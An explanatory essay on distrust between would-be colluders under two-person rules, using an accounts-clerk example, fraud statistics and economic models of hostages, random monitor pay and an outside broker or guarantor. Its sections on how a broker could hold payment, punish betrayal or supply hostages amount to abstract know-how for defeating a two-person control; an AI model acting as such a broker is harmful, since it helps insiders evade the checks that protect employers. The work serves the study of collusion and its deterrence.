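# Distrust between would-be colluders, and the outside broker who might remove it

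## Why two corruptible people often do not act

A two-person rule is a control that requires two authorised people to carry out a sensitive act. A simple example is a payment that needs two signatures. Anna, an accounts clerk, prepares and signs a company's large payments, and Ben, her manager, checks and countersigns each one. If Anna prepares a $200,000 payment to a supplier that has delivered nothing, it doesn't go out unless Ben signs too.

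Anna and Ben could get round the rule by breaking it together and splitting the money. Suppose both would do so if they were sure of each other, which makes them a corruptible pair. They may still work side by side for ten years and never steal anything, because neither is sure. Sociologists, economists and criminologists have studied this kind of distrust among offenders for decades, mostly to explain how criminals manage to work together. Their work also bears on the narrower question of whether the distrust would survive if an outsider, human or machine, could guarantee each side's promise to the other.

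### What the rule guards against

The best-documented two-person rules concern nuclear weapons. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* aims to prevent any lone individual from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or another crucial asset. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires both people to hold a certificate of personal reliability, know the safety requirements of the task, have finished the training, and be able to spot a wrong act promptly. Each must stop such an act and report it. Two people who hold only interim certificates may not form a team.

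All of this describes a pair in which at least one person is honest and paying attention. Units must report a breach of the two-person concept when a lone individual has the opportunity to tamper. Two certified people who had agreed beforehand to tamper together would break their other duties, but they would not meet that definition, because on paper they would be a complete team. Ben's signature has the same weakness. It proves that a second person signed, and the company infers that this person was honest and paying attention.

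Banks call their version the "four eyes principle". *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025) starts with a cashier in much the same position as Anna. The cashier would prefer to steal alone but cannot, so has to find a willing colleague and trust that colleague not to run off with everything.

### Four fears

Before any money moves, Anna has to ask Ben whether he is willing, and he may refuse and report her. Asking is itself misconduct, and she cannot take the question back. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,402 frauds that members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly one fraud in four. Many of those employees were presumably bystanders whom the fraudster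 had not approached, so this figure is only a loose guide to Anna's risk. Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement.

She could sound Ben out with hints, but talk is weak evidence. The sociologist Diego Gambetta devotes the opening chapter of *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), a study of how criminals communicate, to this difficulty. The blog post *Criminal ISO other criminals* reproduces his quotation from Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent who lived among New York mafiosi under a false name: "everybody is suspicious of everybody else until you prove yourself." Despite that suspicion, Pistone stayed undercover for six years. Chris Blattman's *The difficulties of criminal coordination* picks out another case from the chapter. In 1991 a Canadian woman who wanted her husband dead found "Guns for Hire", a firm that put on Wild West shows, in the Yellow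 Pages. She ended up giving $2,000 to an undercover detective and was sentenced to four and a half years.

Suppose Ben agrees and the payment goes through. Anna now has to worry that he will later inform on her to save himself. If an auditor asks about the supplier and Ben sees that the story will not hold, all he has to bargain with is what he knows about Anna. Prosecutors and employers often offer leniency, meaning immunity or a lighter penalty, to an offender who reports the others. Ben knows that Anna can make the same calculation, which gives him a reason to report first. He could do this without malice, and even a sincere wish to stay loyal may give way when an investigation opens. Anna has to judge beforehand how Ben will behave under pressure that neither of them has yet felt.

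The two must also trust each other to divide the money, because whoever receives it can keep all of it or claim that the bank blocked half. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, ask how criminals can trust one another to share the loot fairly after a robbery.

The secret is still a danger after the money has been split. Ben can come back a year later and demand Anna's half in return for his silence, or ask her to sign a second payment that she thinks is reckless. Sometimes Anna is protected because she holds the same secret about Ben, so exposing her would ruin him as well. Gambetta and Przepiorka trace this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined a kidnapper willing to free his prisoner if he could trust him not to talk. Schelling's solution was for the prisoner to confess a crime of his own to the kidnapper, or commit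 one in front of him, so that each could ruin the other. The prisoner's secret then serves as a hostage, something of value that a person forfeits by breaking a promise.

Evidence suggests that real offenders bind themselves in this way. *A matter of mistrust*, an article by Paolo Campana for the RCMP, Canada's federal police, describes his study with Federico Varese of Italian police wiretaps. They coded some 1,400 contacts among 51 members of a Camorra clan near Naples and 295 contacts among 22 members of a Russian mafia group in Rome. Members who shared knowledge of violent acts cooperated more, even on jobs where violence was useless, and this shared knowledge was more strongly linked to cooperation than kinship was. The wiretaps cannot fully establish that the shared knowledge led to the cooperation, since men who already trusted each other may have been more likely to commit violence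 together.

Anna and Ben are badly placed to use the device. Before their first fraud, they have no past crimes to reveal to each other. After it, the hostages may be unequal. In ACFE's cases, employers dismissed 75% of ordinary employees and 68% of managers, while owners and executives lost their posts in only 52% of cases. Those rates come from different frauds of different sizes, but they suggest that partners of different rank may have different amounts to lose. A threat to reveal the information also works only if somebody would act on it. If Anna believes that the company would cover up the fraud to avoid bad publicity, her threat against Ben is empty, as is his against her.

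### Why no court can help

Honest businesses have all of these worries in some form. Partners cheat, suppliers fail to deliver, and former colleagues talk. Businesses trade anyway, largely because they can enforce their contracts. Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) recalls Schelling's remark that the right to be sued is among the most valuable rights in business. That right lets a supplier make promises that strangers will believe, because without a court to enforce them customers would have only the supplier's word.

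Ben can offer Anna only his word that she will get her half. Courts do not enforce agreements to steal, and she could not take her claim to a court, the company or the police without describing the theft. In the University of Cambridge's *Would you trust a cybercriminal?*, a researcher who studies online crime markets makes the same point about hackers, and adds that criminals who meet in person can respond to being cheated with violence, which distance and anonymity rule out online. Two office workers are closer to the hackers because, although they know each other's addresses, very few accounts clerks can credibly threaten violence.

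### The villain's paradox

So far, Anna's difficulty has been that she doesn't know Ben's character well enough to decide whether to ask him. Gambetta argues that knowing it might not help, because the people willing to join a crime are also the most likely to cheat their partners. He calls this the villain's paradox.

Andrighetto and colleagues split the problem into selection and incentives. Anna has to find someone willing to cheat, while avoiding an honest colleague who would report her. She also needs that person to resist the temptation to take everything. Evidence that reassures her about one of these tends to worry her about the other. Suppose she learns that Ben has padded his expenses for years. He now seems much more likely to join her, but much less safe to trust with her $100,000. If she learns instead that he once drove back to a shop to return excess change, she could trust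 him with the money, but he would never accept it. In the laboratory experiment that Andrighetto and colleagues built on this idea, people who had cheated when alone were less trustworthy partners.

The paradox is a tendency and does not always hold. Many people would cheat an employer but never a friend. Gambetta sees reputation as the straightforward solution, since an offender who expects more business has reason to keep promises, whatever his character. Andrighetto and colleagues doubt that this works as well in corruption, because a reputation as a reliable crook also reveals that one is a crook. Ben, who might do this once in his life, has no such reputation anyway.

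He may have known Anna for a long time. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a 2016 KPMG analysis of 750 fraudsters, in which 62% had colluded, and the colluders tended to be more senior and to have served longer than those who acted alone. That would fit colleagues slowly building confidence in each other. It would fit equally well if senior people simply had more chances to collude, and Andrighetto and colleagues warn that nobody knows the make-up of the workforce from which such cases come.

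### Distrust is not honesty

The $200,000 may stay in the bank because Anna or Ben would not steal it, or because both would but neither dares. These two reasons are easy to confuse.

Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in ten would sign a false payment if sure of the partner, and that the company pairs its signatories at random. Both members are willing in one pair out of a hundred. In the other ninety-nine, at least one member's honesty prevents the fraud, even if the two trust each other completely. Distrust can make a difference only in the remaining pair. Anna is in that pair, but she does not know that Ben is willing, and as far as she can tell there is a nine in ten chance that he would refuse. Her fear of a refusal comes from the honesty of other employees. It would fade in a company where everyone stole, whereas her fears about the money and the blackmail would, if anything,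 grow.

In most of social life, distrust of this kind is a loss. Gambetta (2000), in *Mafia*, describes southern Italy as a place where for centuries people have failed to cooperate even when cooperation would have benefited them all. Distrust between Anna and Ben harms them as would-be thieves but benefits the company, so an employer might want to preserve it and even add to it. Vetting and training promote honesty among the people who sign, whereas rotating staff so that no two people sign together for long limits what they know about each other. Campana suggests a similar tactic for the police, who could seize some drugs at random without announcing it and leave the traffickers wondering who took them.

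It is very hard to say how much theft distrust prevents, because there is no record of the proposals that nobody dared to make. Recorded frauds show that it often fails. In ACFE's cases, one perpetrator acted alone in 51%, two acted together in 18%, and three or more in 31%. The median loss was $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more, and 62% of the corruption cases involved more than one person. ACFE's members can only count frauds that somebody discovered. Pairs who trust each other well may be missing because nobody caught them, and larger groups may be over-represented because more people can talk, so the low share of two-person frauds is not good evidence that distrust deters pairs.

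### What a broker could sell

If Anna and Ben don't trust each other, someone else might supply that trust for a fee. A broker is an outside party who brings colluders together or stands between them. A guarantor is a broker who also backs each side's promise by holding payment, checking performance, compensating for a breach or punishing it. Anna's fears suggest six services that such a person could offer.

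| Service | What it would do for Anna and Ben | Fear that it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding partners | Brings together two people who are both willing | Refusal and a report |
| Vouching for them | Puts the broker's own word behind each one's silence and good faith | Refusal and a report; later informing; theft of the gain |
| Holding payment | Keeps the money out of both partners' hands until each has done what was agreed (escrow) | Theft of the gain |
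| Checking performance | Establishes who did what, so that excuses fail | Theft of the gain |
| Punishing betrayal | Makes a broken promise cost more than it brings | Later informing; theft of the gain; blackmail |
| Keeping the partners unknown to each other | Leaves each with nobody to name or threaten | Later informing; blackmail |

A broker's services are more useful to some pairs than to others. Anna and Ben see each other's signatures every day, so a broker could hardly keep them strangers. For two people in different firms or countries, anonymity may be the service most worth buying, and brokers do seem to be more common when the parties are far apart. In *How Is Illegal Activity Organized?*, a set of research slides covering 6,204 classified cases across five types of crime, Sigstad reports intermediaries in 57% of cross-border cases and 26% of domestic ones. His explanation is that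 trust takes years to build, while a broker can be hired at once.

A broker also creates a new difficulty, because Anna must now approach a third person. The broker may be an undercover detective and will know everything about both partners, and Anna can't take the broker to court any more than she can Ben. According to Gambetta and Przepiorka, one advantage of exchanging secrets is that the partners need not hand control to a dangerous enforcer such as a mafia. It is therefore unclear whether the six services remove the protection that distrust gives the company, or leave Anna as afraid of the broker as she was of Ben.

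## The game between two would-be colluders

Anna is in effect betting on Ben, and a small model shows how good her odds must be for the bet to be worthwhile. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are not taken from a real fraud.

Each partner gains g if both act and both stay silent, and loses L if the other informs. L covers all the consequences of exposure, from losing a job to going to prison. Let q be the chance that Anna's partner is reliable, meaning that he will take part and keep quiet. Anna's expected gain from acting is qg − (1 − q)L, which is positive only when q exceeds L/(g + L).

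Half of the false payment is $100,000, which we use as the unit, so g is 1. If exposure would cost Anna $900,000 over the rest of her life, L is 9 and q has to exceed 0.90. If she thinks Ben is 85% reliable, she would lose $50,000 on average by going ahead with him, even though he would probably never betray her. Ben has to make the same calculation about Anna. If she is 95% sure of him but he is only 80% sure of her, they won't collude.

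In other words, the odds that the partner is reliable must be better than L to g, here nine to one. Odds show the effect of changing the stakes more clearly than probabilities do. Doubling the penalty raises the threshold probability only from 0.90 to about 0.95, but Anna now needs odds of eighteen to one, so her evidence about Ben has to be twice as strong. A bigger theft lowers the odds she needs. If the two signatures could release $2 million and the penalty stayed the same, slightly worse than even odds would be enough. Capping what two people can release together therefore also protects a company against pairs who barely trust each other.

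The model is too simple because it treats Ben's reliability as fixed. Ben might never inform on a loyal partner and still inform on one he thinks is about to inform on him. Anna then has to worry about what Ben believes about her, and he has the same worry about her beliefs. Two people with no wish to betray each other can therefore both be right to hold back.

### How much Anna would have to learn

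Imagine an office where Anna has ten colleagues. Eight are honest and would report her for asking. One is corruptible and reliable, and one is corruptible but would inform on her later. (This office has twice the share of corruptible people that the earlier example of random pairing had.)

Suppose Anna already knows that Ben is one of the two corruptible colleagues. Her odds that he is the reliable one are even, and she needs them to be nine to one. By Bayes's rule, her new odds equal her old odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability if Ben is reliable to its probability if he is unreliable. She therefore needs a signal that a reliable partner is nine times as likely to give as an unreliable one. A remark that 90% of reliable partners and 10% of unreliable ones would make is just strong enough.

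If she doesn't know that Ben is corruptible, she starts from odds of one to nine and needs a signal that a corruptible colleague is 81 times more likely to give than any of the other nine. A signal would be strong enough if, for example, 81% of corruptible people gave it and only 1% of everyone else did. It is hard to think of anything Ben could say over lunch that would be so telling.

The 81 is nine times nine, because Anna has two things to find out. Evidence that no honest person would give, such as a false expense claim, rules out the eight honest colleagues and raises her odds from one to nine up to even. She then needs another factor of nine to tell the loyal crook from the treacherous one. She may need more because of the villain's paradox. If treacherous people were twice as likely as loyal ones to pad their expenses, her odds after seeing the false claim would be one to two, and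 she would need a factor of eighteen.

These figures also hold only if an honest colleague does Anna as much harm as a treacherous one. In many offices an honest colleague would do less, since plenty of honest people would say no and try to forget the conversation. If six of the eight would do that, only three colleagues out of ten could hurt her and the factor falls from 81 to 27. So part of the protection comes from honest employees being willing to report an improper proposal as well as refuse it.

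### Signals that a traitor cannot afford

Evidence this strong rarely comes from talk, because a traitor can say whatever a loyal partner would say. The economist Michael Spence set out the general solution in the 1970s, using education as his example. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find the degree too hard to be worth getting. The signal works because it is harder for one group to send than for the other, so it would fail if it were equally hard for everyone.

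Anna's case is harder than the employer's because a treacherous Ben may gain more from her trust than a loyal Ben, who gains 1, his half of the money. Let R be the total an informer ends up with, counted in money and including the value of a lighter punishment, and suppose R is 4. A useful signal must then cost a loyal partner less than 1 and a traitor more than 4. A gesture that costs everyone 3 would be worse than useless, because only a traitor would find it worth making.

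Such signals are scarce. Committing a crime in front of Anna would be fairly good proof that Ben is not an honest employee or a detective, since either would face severe consequences for it. But it is no proof that Ben is reliable, because a treacherous thief has as little to lose by committing the crime as a loyal one.

### Hostages

Anna can use a hostage without knowing what Ben is like, because it changes what he stands to gain by informing. If he stays silent he keeps g, and if he informs he gets R but forfeits a hostage worth H. He does at least as well by staying silent when g + H is at least R. With g at 1 and R at 4, the hostage has to be worth at least 3, or $300,000. Ben would then keep quiet even if he cared only about money.

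A cash deposit can bind both colluders only if neither can keep the other's money. Suppose Anna and Ben each hand the other $300,000. Ben now loses his $300,000 by informing, but he keeps Anna's $300,000, so he is as tempted as he was before. If only Ben pays a deposit, he is less tempted to inform, but Anna is more tempted because she can keep his money.

A good hostage is therefore something that its owner would hate to lose and its holder has no use for. Oliver Williamson, who used hostages to explain how firms in lawful trade bind themselves to each other, emphasized this point. The confession by Schelling's prisoner roughly qualifies, since the kidnapper gains nothing from it unless he turns to blackmail.

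The threat must also still work when Anna needs it. If investigators are about to uncover Ben's secret anyway, the threat of revealing it no longer deters him. And Anna can punish a betrayal only if she knows that it took place. If the company hides where its tips come from, so that she has only an even chance of learning that Ben informed, the hostage must be worth 6 to have the same effect. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a similar problem, in which a wrongdoer can credibly threaten to retaliate against whoever seems likely to have reported him. They propose weakening the link between report and response. If an employer sometimes investigates without a tip and sometimes ignores one, the wrongdoer is less able to tell whether someone reported him, but the employer acts less often on good information.

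### Repetition, and the act done once

If Anna and Ben expect to steal together again, the prospect of future thefts can deter betrayal as a hostage would, without needing anyone to hold it. Let D be Ben's one-time gain from betraying Anna, beyond the share he would get by staying loyal. With the figures used so far, D is 4 − 1 = 3. Betrayal ends the partnership, so Ben loses g on every later occasion.

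The value of those later occasions depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of each unit of gain due next time. It is lower when people are impatient or when there may be no next time. Future gains are worth δg + δ²g + δ³g + ..., or δg/(1 − δ) in total. Loyalty is worthwhile when this total is at least D, which means δ must be at least D/(D + g). For D = 3 and g = 1, that minimum is 0.75. At that value the future gains are worth 3, the same as the smallest hostage that would have kept Ben quiet.

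An employer can lower δ without knowing who is corrupt. Suppose each fraud has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, which would end the series. If the partners are perfectly patient, δ is then 0.8, still high enough to sustain their collusion. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the company moves Anna or Ben to another department before the next opportunity, δ falls to 0.6 and they can no longer sustain it.

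For an act done once, δ is zero, so the condition fails for any positive D, however small the temptation. A fixed number of thefts, known in advance, is hardly better. Both partners expect betrayal at the last theft because there is no later one to lose. They then have no reason to stay loyal at the theft before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier theft. An auditor's arrival has much the same effect on a partnership meant to last for years, because both partners can see that there will be no more thefts. Repetition is therefore good at preventing quarrels over money in quiet times, but it does little to stop anyone from informing once an investigation has begun.

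Many of the acts that most need a two-person rule, such as tampering with a nuclear weapon, would happen only once. But the colluders' relationship can continue after the crime, which gives them a reason not to betray each other. Two brothers who carry out a single theft have the rest of their family life to lose if one betrays the other, and old friends are in a similar position. The argument for distrust applies with full force to strangers, and to colleagues who share little besides an office.

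### What if the colluders can rely on each other?

Economists who study organisations mostly assume instead that colluders keep their promises to each other, and ask what an employer can still do about them. Tirole (1985) opened this line of research with *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1986. The paper describes an organisation with three levels: a principal who wants the work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. These could be, for example, a manager, a foreman and a worker, or a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

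In his main illustration, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer checks a sample. The firm learns about quality only from the engineer's report. If the firm can monitor every payment between the two, it can easily get the truth by paying the engineer a flat salary, so that he gains nothing by lying, and paying the worker less when the report lists more faults.

Hidden payments ruin this arrangement. The worker loses money with every fault the engineer reports, so the two can pick whichever report brings them the most money from the firm and split it. They will always pick the same report, so the firm learns nothing from it. In this extreme case, the firm can't get any information however much it pays, when a salary would otherwise have bought all of it, and it would do better not to employ the engineer. Tirole points out that the result is less bleak if the firm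 can observe something else that is correlated with quality, because it can then tie the engineer's pay to that and give him a reason to be strict.

The worker and engineer have a side contract, a secret agreement between members of an organisation against the organisation's interest. Tirole treats it as binding, so the engineer never takes the worker's money and then reports the faults anyway, and the worker never withholds the money after a favourable report. In the model of Anna and Ben, this means setting q at 1. His result is therefore useful for measuring how exposed a firm would be if its employees had no reason to distrust each other, but it does not describe most offices.

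Tirole was aware of the gap and looked to evidence for how such coalitions hold together. He thought that hidden payments in practice are mostly not money, and that long relationships help people enforce them. He used this to explain why organisations hire outside consultants and why states keep independent corps of civil servants who move from post to post. He drew on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who had found in a Paris accounting agency and in the French tobacco monopoly that foremen usually sided with their workers and that managers could get little out of them. Crozier's findings show that supervisors do shield the people they supervise, but are weaker evidence for binding side contracts, since a foreman may protect his workers because he likes them or has to face them every morning.

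### Spoiling the bargain

Even partners who trust each other completely have to agree on a price. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang 2017, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) proposes to try to prevent that agreement by randomising the pay of the monitor, the person whose report matters, and telling only the monitor the amount.

Suppose a factory owner has broken a pollution rule and faces a $10,000 penalty if an inspector reports it, so a false report is worth $10,000 to him. The inspector loses his pay if he lies, because his employer always finds out eventually, though too late to punish the factory. If everyone knows that the pay is $6,500, any bribe between $6,500 and $10,000 leaves both men better off. The owner offers slightly more than $6,500, the inspector accepts, and collusion always succeeds.

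Now the employer pays the inspector either $4,000 or $9,000, with equal chance, and the owner doesn't know which. The average is still $6,500. If the owner offers just over $9,000, every inspector will accept, and he comes out about $1,000 ahead. If he offers just over $4,000, only an inspector paid $4,000 will accept, so he comes out about $6,000 ahead half the time, or $3,000 on average. He therefore makes the lower offer, and the collusion fails half the time.

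| Inspector's pay | Owner's best bribe | Chance that the inspector accepts | Owner's average gain from bribery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6,500, known to the owner | Just over $6,500 | 100% | $3,500 |
| $4,000 or $9,000, unknown to the owner | Just over $4,000 | 50% | $3,000 |

A bribe of $9,500 would have suited both men in every case. The deal fails because the owner is trying not to overpay. Talking doesn't help him, since an inspector who earns $4,000 would gain by claiming to earn $9,000 and asking for more. A payslip would prove the inspector's wage, so Ortner and Chassang assume that monitors cannot prove what they earn.

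This lottery is much better at exposing violations than at preventing them. When pay is fixed at $6,500, breaking the rule costs the owner $6,500 in bribes, so he breaks it whenever he would gain more than that. Under the lottery, he expects to pay half of $4,000 plus half of the $10,000 penalty, or $7,000, so the only additional violations it prevents are those worth between $6,500 and $7,000 to him. Employers care more about the pollution than about the bribe, so they would do better with a different lottery that has the same average pay. By Ortner and Chassang's formula for two levels of pay, the employer should pay about 19% of inspectors nothing and the rest about $8,060. The owner then expects to lose about $8,060 by breaking the rule, whichever bribe he chooses.

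Their own model is more general. The employer catches a false report only with probability d, and "pay" means pay beyond what the monitor could earn elsewhere. The owner gains b from the crime, and the penalty is k. A monitor who lies loses d times his pay on average. To deter the crime with fixed pay, the employer must make that expected loss as large as the owner's gain, so pay must be b/d. If b is $5,000, k is $10,000 and d is one in four, each monitor has to earn $20,000. Without collusion, the employer would need to pay nothing extra, because a monitor who is offered no bribe has no reason to lie.

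Random pay is far cheaper in this model. Paying half the monitors $20,000 and the other half nothing deters the same crime at an average of $10,000. The best scheme spreads pay over the whole range from zero to b/d, and the share of monitors who earn w or less is (k − b)/(k − dw). With these figures, half the monitors still earn nothing extra, and the average falls to about $6,100. Ortner and Chassang find that the saving exceeds half whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain from the crime.

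The calculation gives the owner all the bargaining power. In the fuller version of the model, the monitor sometimes names the price, and then his secret does not prevent collusion. He asks for the full $10,000 and the owner pays it. The deal saves the owner nothing, so it gives him no reason to break the rule.

### When secret pay backfires

The savings from random pay shrink, and may vanish, when inspectors already differ in how much they would mind taking a bribe and the owner can't tell them apart. Ortner and Chassang model this as a private reluctance to lie. If mild reluctance is common and strong reluctance is rare, random pay still beats fixed pay. If stronger reluctance is more common than weaker reluctance, all the way up to the size of the penalty, fixed pay is better. In that second case, the owner is already unsure whether an inspector will accept his bribe, and cutting some inspectors'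 pay makes more of them willing to take it than raising others' pay makes unwilling.

An employer rarely knows how reluctance varies among its inspectors. It also can't learn much from the total number of violations they report, because a rise may mean more crime, or the same crime with fewer successful bribes. Ortner and Chassang prove that when an employer switches from fixed to random pay, reports can rise or fall whether crime rises or falls. They cite research on India by Iyer and colleagues, in which reports of crimes against women increased after more women entered local government, even though the crimes became less common.

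They get round this by comparing inspectors at different levels of pay under the existing scheme. Suppose most inspectors earn $6,500 and a few earn $4,000 or $9,000. In a year, 2% of the low-paid, 5% of the middle group and 12% of the well-paid report a violation. Owners can't see anyone's pay, so all three groups face the same mix of owners and the same bribes. Moving equal numbers of inspectors from the middle group to each extreme would leave the wage bill unchanged and raise the average reporting rate of those moved from 5% to 7%. More bribes would fail, so breaking the rule would be less profitable, and a small change of this kind would reduce crime. The method works only for small steps because owners will adjust their bribes, and the employer has to wait for new figures before taking the next step.

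The paper proposes a method for using data but has no dataset of its own, and it reports no test by an inspectorate. Its closest real example is Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. The officers were in effect monitors who would accept only a very high bribe, and contractors could not tell them from ordinary monitors. The arrests fit the prediction that people offer low bribes and are sometimes refused, but they do not show that bribery became rarer.

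Secret differences in salary would also cause resentment, and Ortner and Chassang concede that monitors who think the scheme unfair may become easier to bribe. They suggest instead varying how often employers recheck each monitor's work. More frequent checks don't hurt an honest monitor, but they make taking a bribe riskier, and the person offering the bribe doesn't know which monitors are checked more often.

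Anna's company could do the same with its signatories. If it audits some closely and others hardly at all, and tells each one privately, Anna can no longer assume that half the money will satisfy Ben. He may want $80,000 to sign, or $180,000. Unlike the owner and the inspector, Anna and Ben would bargain before the fraud, when there is no violation yet to cover up. Ortner and Chassang find that the main results survive this change of timing. The employer would then have to count reports of attempted bribery, because when bargaining fails there is no fraud to report.

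Secret scrutiny does not depend on distrust between the partners. Ortner and Chassang, like Tirole, assume that the monitor does what he promised once the two sides agree. The scheme could therefore still protect a company whose employees could rely on each other completely, provided that nobody could verify for Anna how closely the company was watching Ben. A related proposal, *Deterring bribery with Scotch Hold'em Poker*, gives every player secret information. Each then has to wonder why the other is willing to accept the terms, much as a buyer wonders why someone is selling a used car so cheaply.

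## Models of an outside guarantor

Suppose Anna and Ben hire a guarantor, who takes a fee f from each of them if the fraud succeeds and pays Anna compensation s if Ben informs. Anna now gains g − f with a reliable partner and loses L − s with an unreliable one, so she expects to gain only if the chance that Ben is reliable exceeds (L − s)/(g − f + L − s).

If g stays at 1, or $100,000, and L at 9, then with a fee of 0.2 and compensation of 6, Anna stands to gain 0.8 or lose 3. Her threshold falls only from 0.90 to 0.79. The promise of $600,000 lets her accept Ben if he is 85% reliable, when before she would have had to turn him down. She would still have to turn down a colleague who is as likely to inform as not.

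If Ben is 85% reliable, the guarantor collects an average of $17,000 from Anna and pays her an average of $90,000. He loses $73,000 on average, while Anna's average result improves from a loss of $50,000 to a gain of $23,000. He breaks even only if Ben is about 97% reliable, and Anna would have gone ahead with such a partner on her own. So if the guarantor knows no more about Ben than Anna does, compensation only moves the loss from her to him. A nervous Anna might still pay for it, as people pay to insure their houses. She can also infer that a guarantor who offers these terms is either very sure of Ben or does not intend to pay.

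### Punishing the partner

A guarantor who can't afford to insure Anna can instead threaten to punish Ben for informing. Ben keeps 0.8 after the fee if he stays loyal. If informing would bring him a reward of 3, he does at least as well by keeping quiet once his expected punishment reaches 2.2. With the informer's total of 4 from the earlier hostage example, the expected punishment must reach 3.2. As with a hostage, the threatened punishment must be twice as large if the guarantor would detect only half of all betrayals. The guarantor's fee adds 0.2 to the expected punishment needed, because it reduces what Ben keeps by staying loyal.

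Punishment doesn't change Anna's threshold for trusting a partner, but it increases the number of people who meet it. Without compensation, the fee raises that threshold slightly, to 9/9.8 or 0.918. If half of her corruptible colleagues would inform when nothing stopped them, the guarantor has to frighten about 84% of those informers into silence before she can safely pick a corruptible colleague at random. He may be unable to silence some of them, such as an undercover investigator.

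A guarantor also makes cash hostages work. When Anna and Ben exchanged deposits, the two cancelled out. If the guarantor holds both deposits and keeps that of whoever informs, each of them has something to lose by informing. He could also pass Ben's forfeited deposit to Anna, which would fund some of the compensation he could not otherwise afford. But with the informer's total at 4, each deposit has to be 3.2, so he would be holding $640,000 of their money to earn fees of $40,000.

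### The broker may be the one who talks

The example so far assumes that the guarantor keeps his word, but he might inform on Anna and Ben or disappear with the money. Suppose that his reliability is independent of Ben's, that he pays no compensation, and that Anna loses the same 9 whether he or Ben informs. Anna should then accept only if the chance that both men are reliable exceeds 0.918. If Ben is 95% reliable and the guarantor is 98% reliable, that chance is 0.931 and she should accept. If both are 95% reliable, it is 0.9025 and she should refuse.

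| How reliable the broker is | How reliable Ben must be |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 91.8% |
| 98% | 93.7% |
| 95% | 96.7% |
| 92% | 99.8% |
| Below 91.8% | No partner is good enough |

Without a broker, Anna would have gone ahead with a 95% reliable Ben. Adding a broker who is no more reliable than Ben and doesn't change his behaviour therefore prevents the fraud.

The scheme's value to Anna depends heavily on how the broker might betray her. If the 95% reliable broker might run off with the money but would never inform, the worst he can do is take her share, and she stays out of prison. The scheme is then still worth about $27,000 to her on average. If he might inform, she loses about $16,000 on average. In a fraud with stakes like these, she should worry more about who could inform on her than about who holds the money.

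### What a guarantor does not know

The factory owner and the inspector in the random-pay example had a different problem. Their promises always held, but their deals still failed half the time because the owner didn't know what the inspector earned. It is less obvious whether a guarantor would help them.

Economists' standard device for studying this is an imagined third party who arranges and enforces a side contract between the colluders. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) used it to study colluders who keep secrets from each other. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998; published in *Econometrica* in 2000) developed it further. In that model, a government wants to know how much two residents value a public good, such as a park, before deciding how much to provide and how to tax them. Each resident is tempted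 to understate its value to him. Under the side contract, the residents privately tell the third party what the park is worth to them. He then tells them what to report to the government and enforces payments between them. He wants the pair to do as well as possible, but he has no money of his own to add and knows nothing about either resident except what they tell him. If either refuses the contract, each deals with the government alone.

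The third party's ignorance matters because the residents have as much reason to mislead him as to mislead the government. A resident who claims to care little about the park can demand more from the other for going along with the plan. The third party must therefore make honesty more profitable than lying, and the money has to come out of the gains from colluding. Some schemes that would have benefited both residents don't produce large enough gains to cover this.

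How far this protects the government depends on how closely the two residents' tastes are related. If their tastes are unrelated, Laffont and Martimort find that the government does as well as if nobody could collude. If their tastes are almost identical, collusion again does the government very little harm. The government can break up the residents' agreement by refusing to build anything when their reports differ, and it forgoes a park only in the rare case where they really do disagree. Between these extremes, collusion does harm the government. When tastes are weakly related, the government faces much the same limits as if the residents had no secrets from each other, so it cannot depend on hidden information to prevent collusion.

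Laffont and Martimort describe the third party as a modelling shortcut that stands in for the repeated dealings through which people actually come to collude, since no court would enforce their contract. The model gives an upper limit on what the colluders could achieve, assuming the guarantor knows only what they choose to tell him.

### Adding a broker to the random-pay example

In the bribery example, only one side has a secret. Mookherjee (2020) studies a similar case, in which an expert colludes with someone he assesses, as a credit rating agency might with a borrower. Only a one-sided secret hampers their collusion. In the factory, a false report saved the owner $10,000 and cost the inspector his pay. The best offer the owner could make on his own earned him $3,000 on average.

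Now suppose a broker enforces whatever the owner and the inspector agree. He arranges for an inspector who earns $4,000 always to collude, and for one who earns $9,000 to collude with probability x. In thousands of dollars, the better-paid inspector must receive 9 whenever he colludes. The lower-paid inspector could gain 5x by pretending to be the better-paid one, so the broker has to give him 4 + 5x to make him admit what he earns. The owner gains 10 − 4 − 5x from the lower-paid inspector and x(10 − 9) from the better-paid one. Each is equally likely, so the owner's average gain is ½(6 − 5x) + ½x, or 3 − 2x.

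An owner who can get 3 alone will refuse any scheme in which x is above zero. The broker's promises are fully reliable, but to bring in the expensive inspector he has to overpay the cheap one, and the owner bears the cost.

This argument assumes that the inspector already knows his pay when the broker approaches him. If both men could sign up before he found out, the broker could fix the bribe at $9,000 in every case and charge the inspector $2,250 to join. The inspector would expect to gain $2,500 from the bribe, or $250 after the fee. The owner would get $1,000 from the bribery plus the joining fee, a total of $3,250, which is better than $3,000, and every deal would go through. An inspector who knows he earns $9,000 gains nothing from a $9,000 bribe, so he would not pay to join. An employer who uses secret pay should therefore tell inspectors what they earn before anyone has a chance to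 bribe them.

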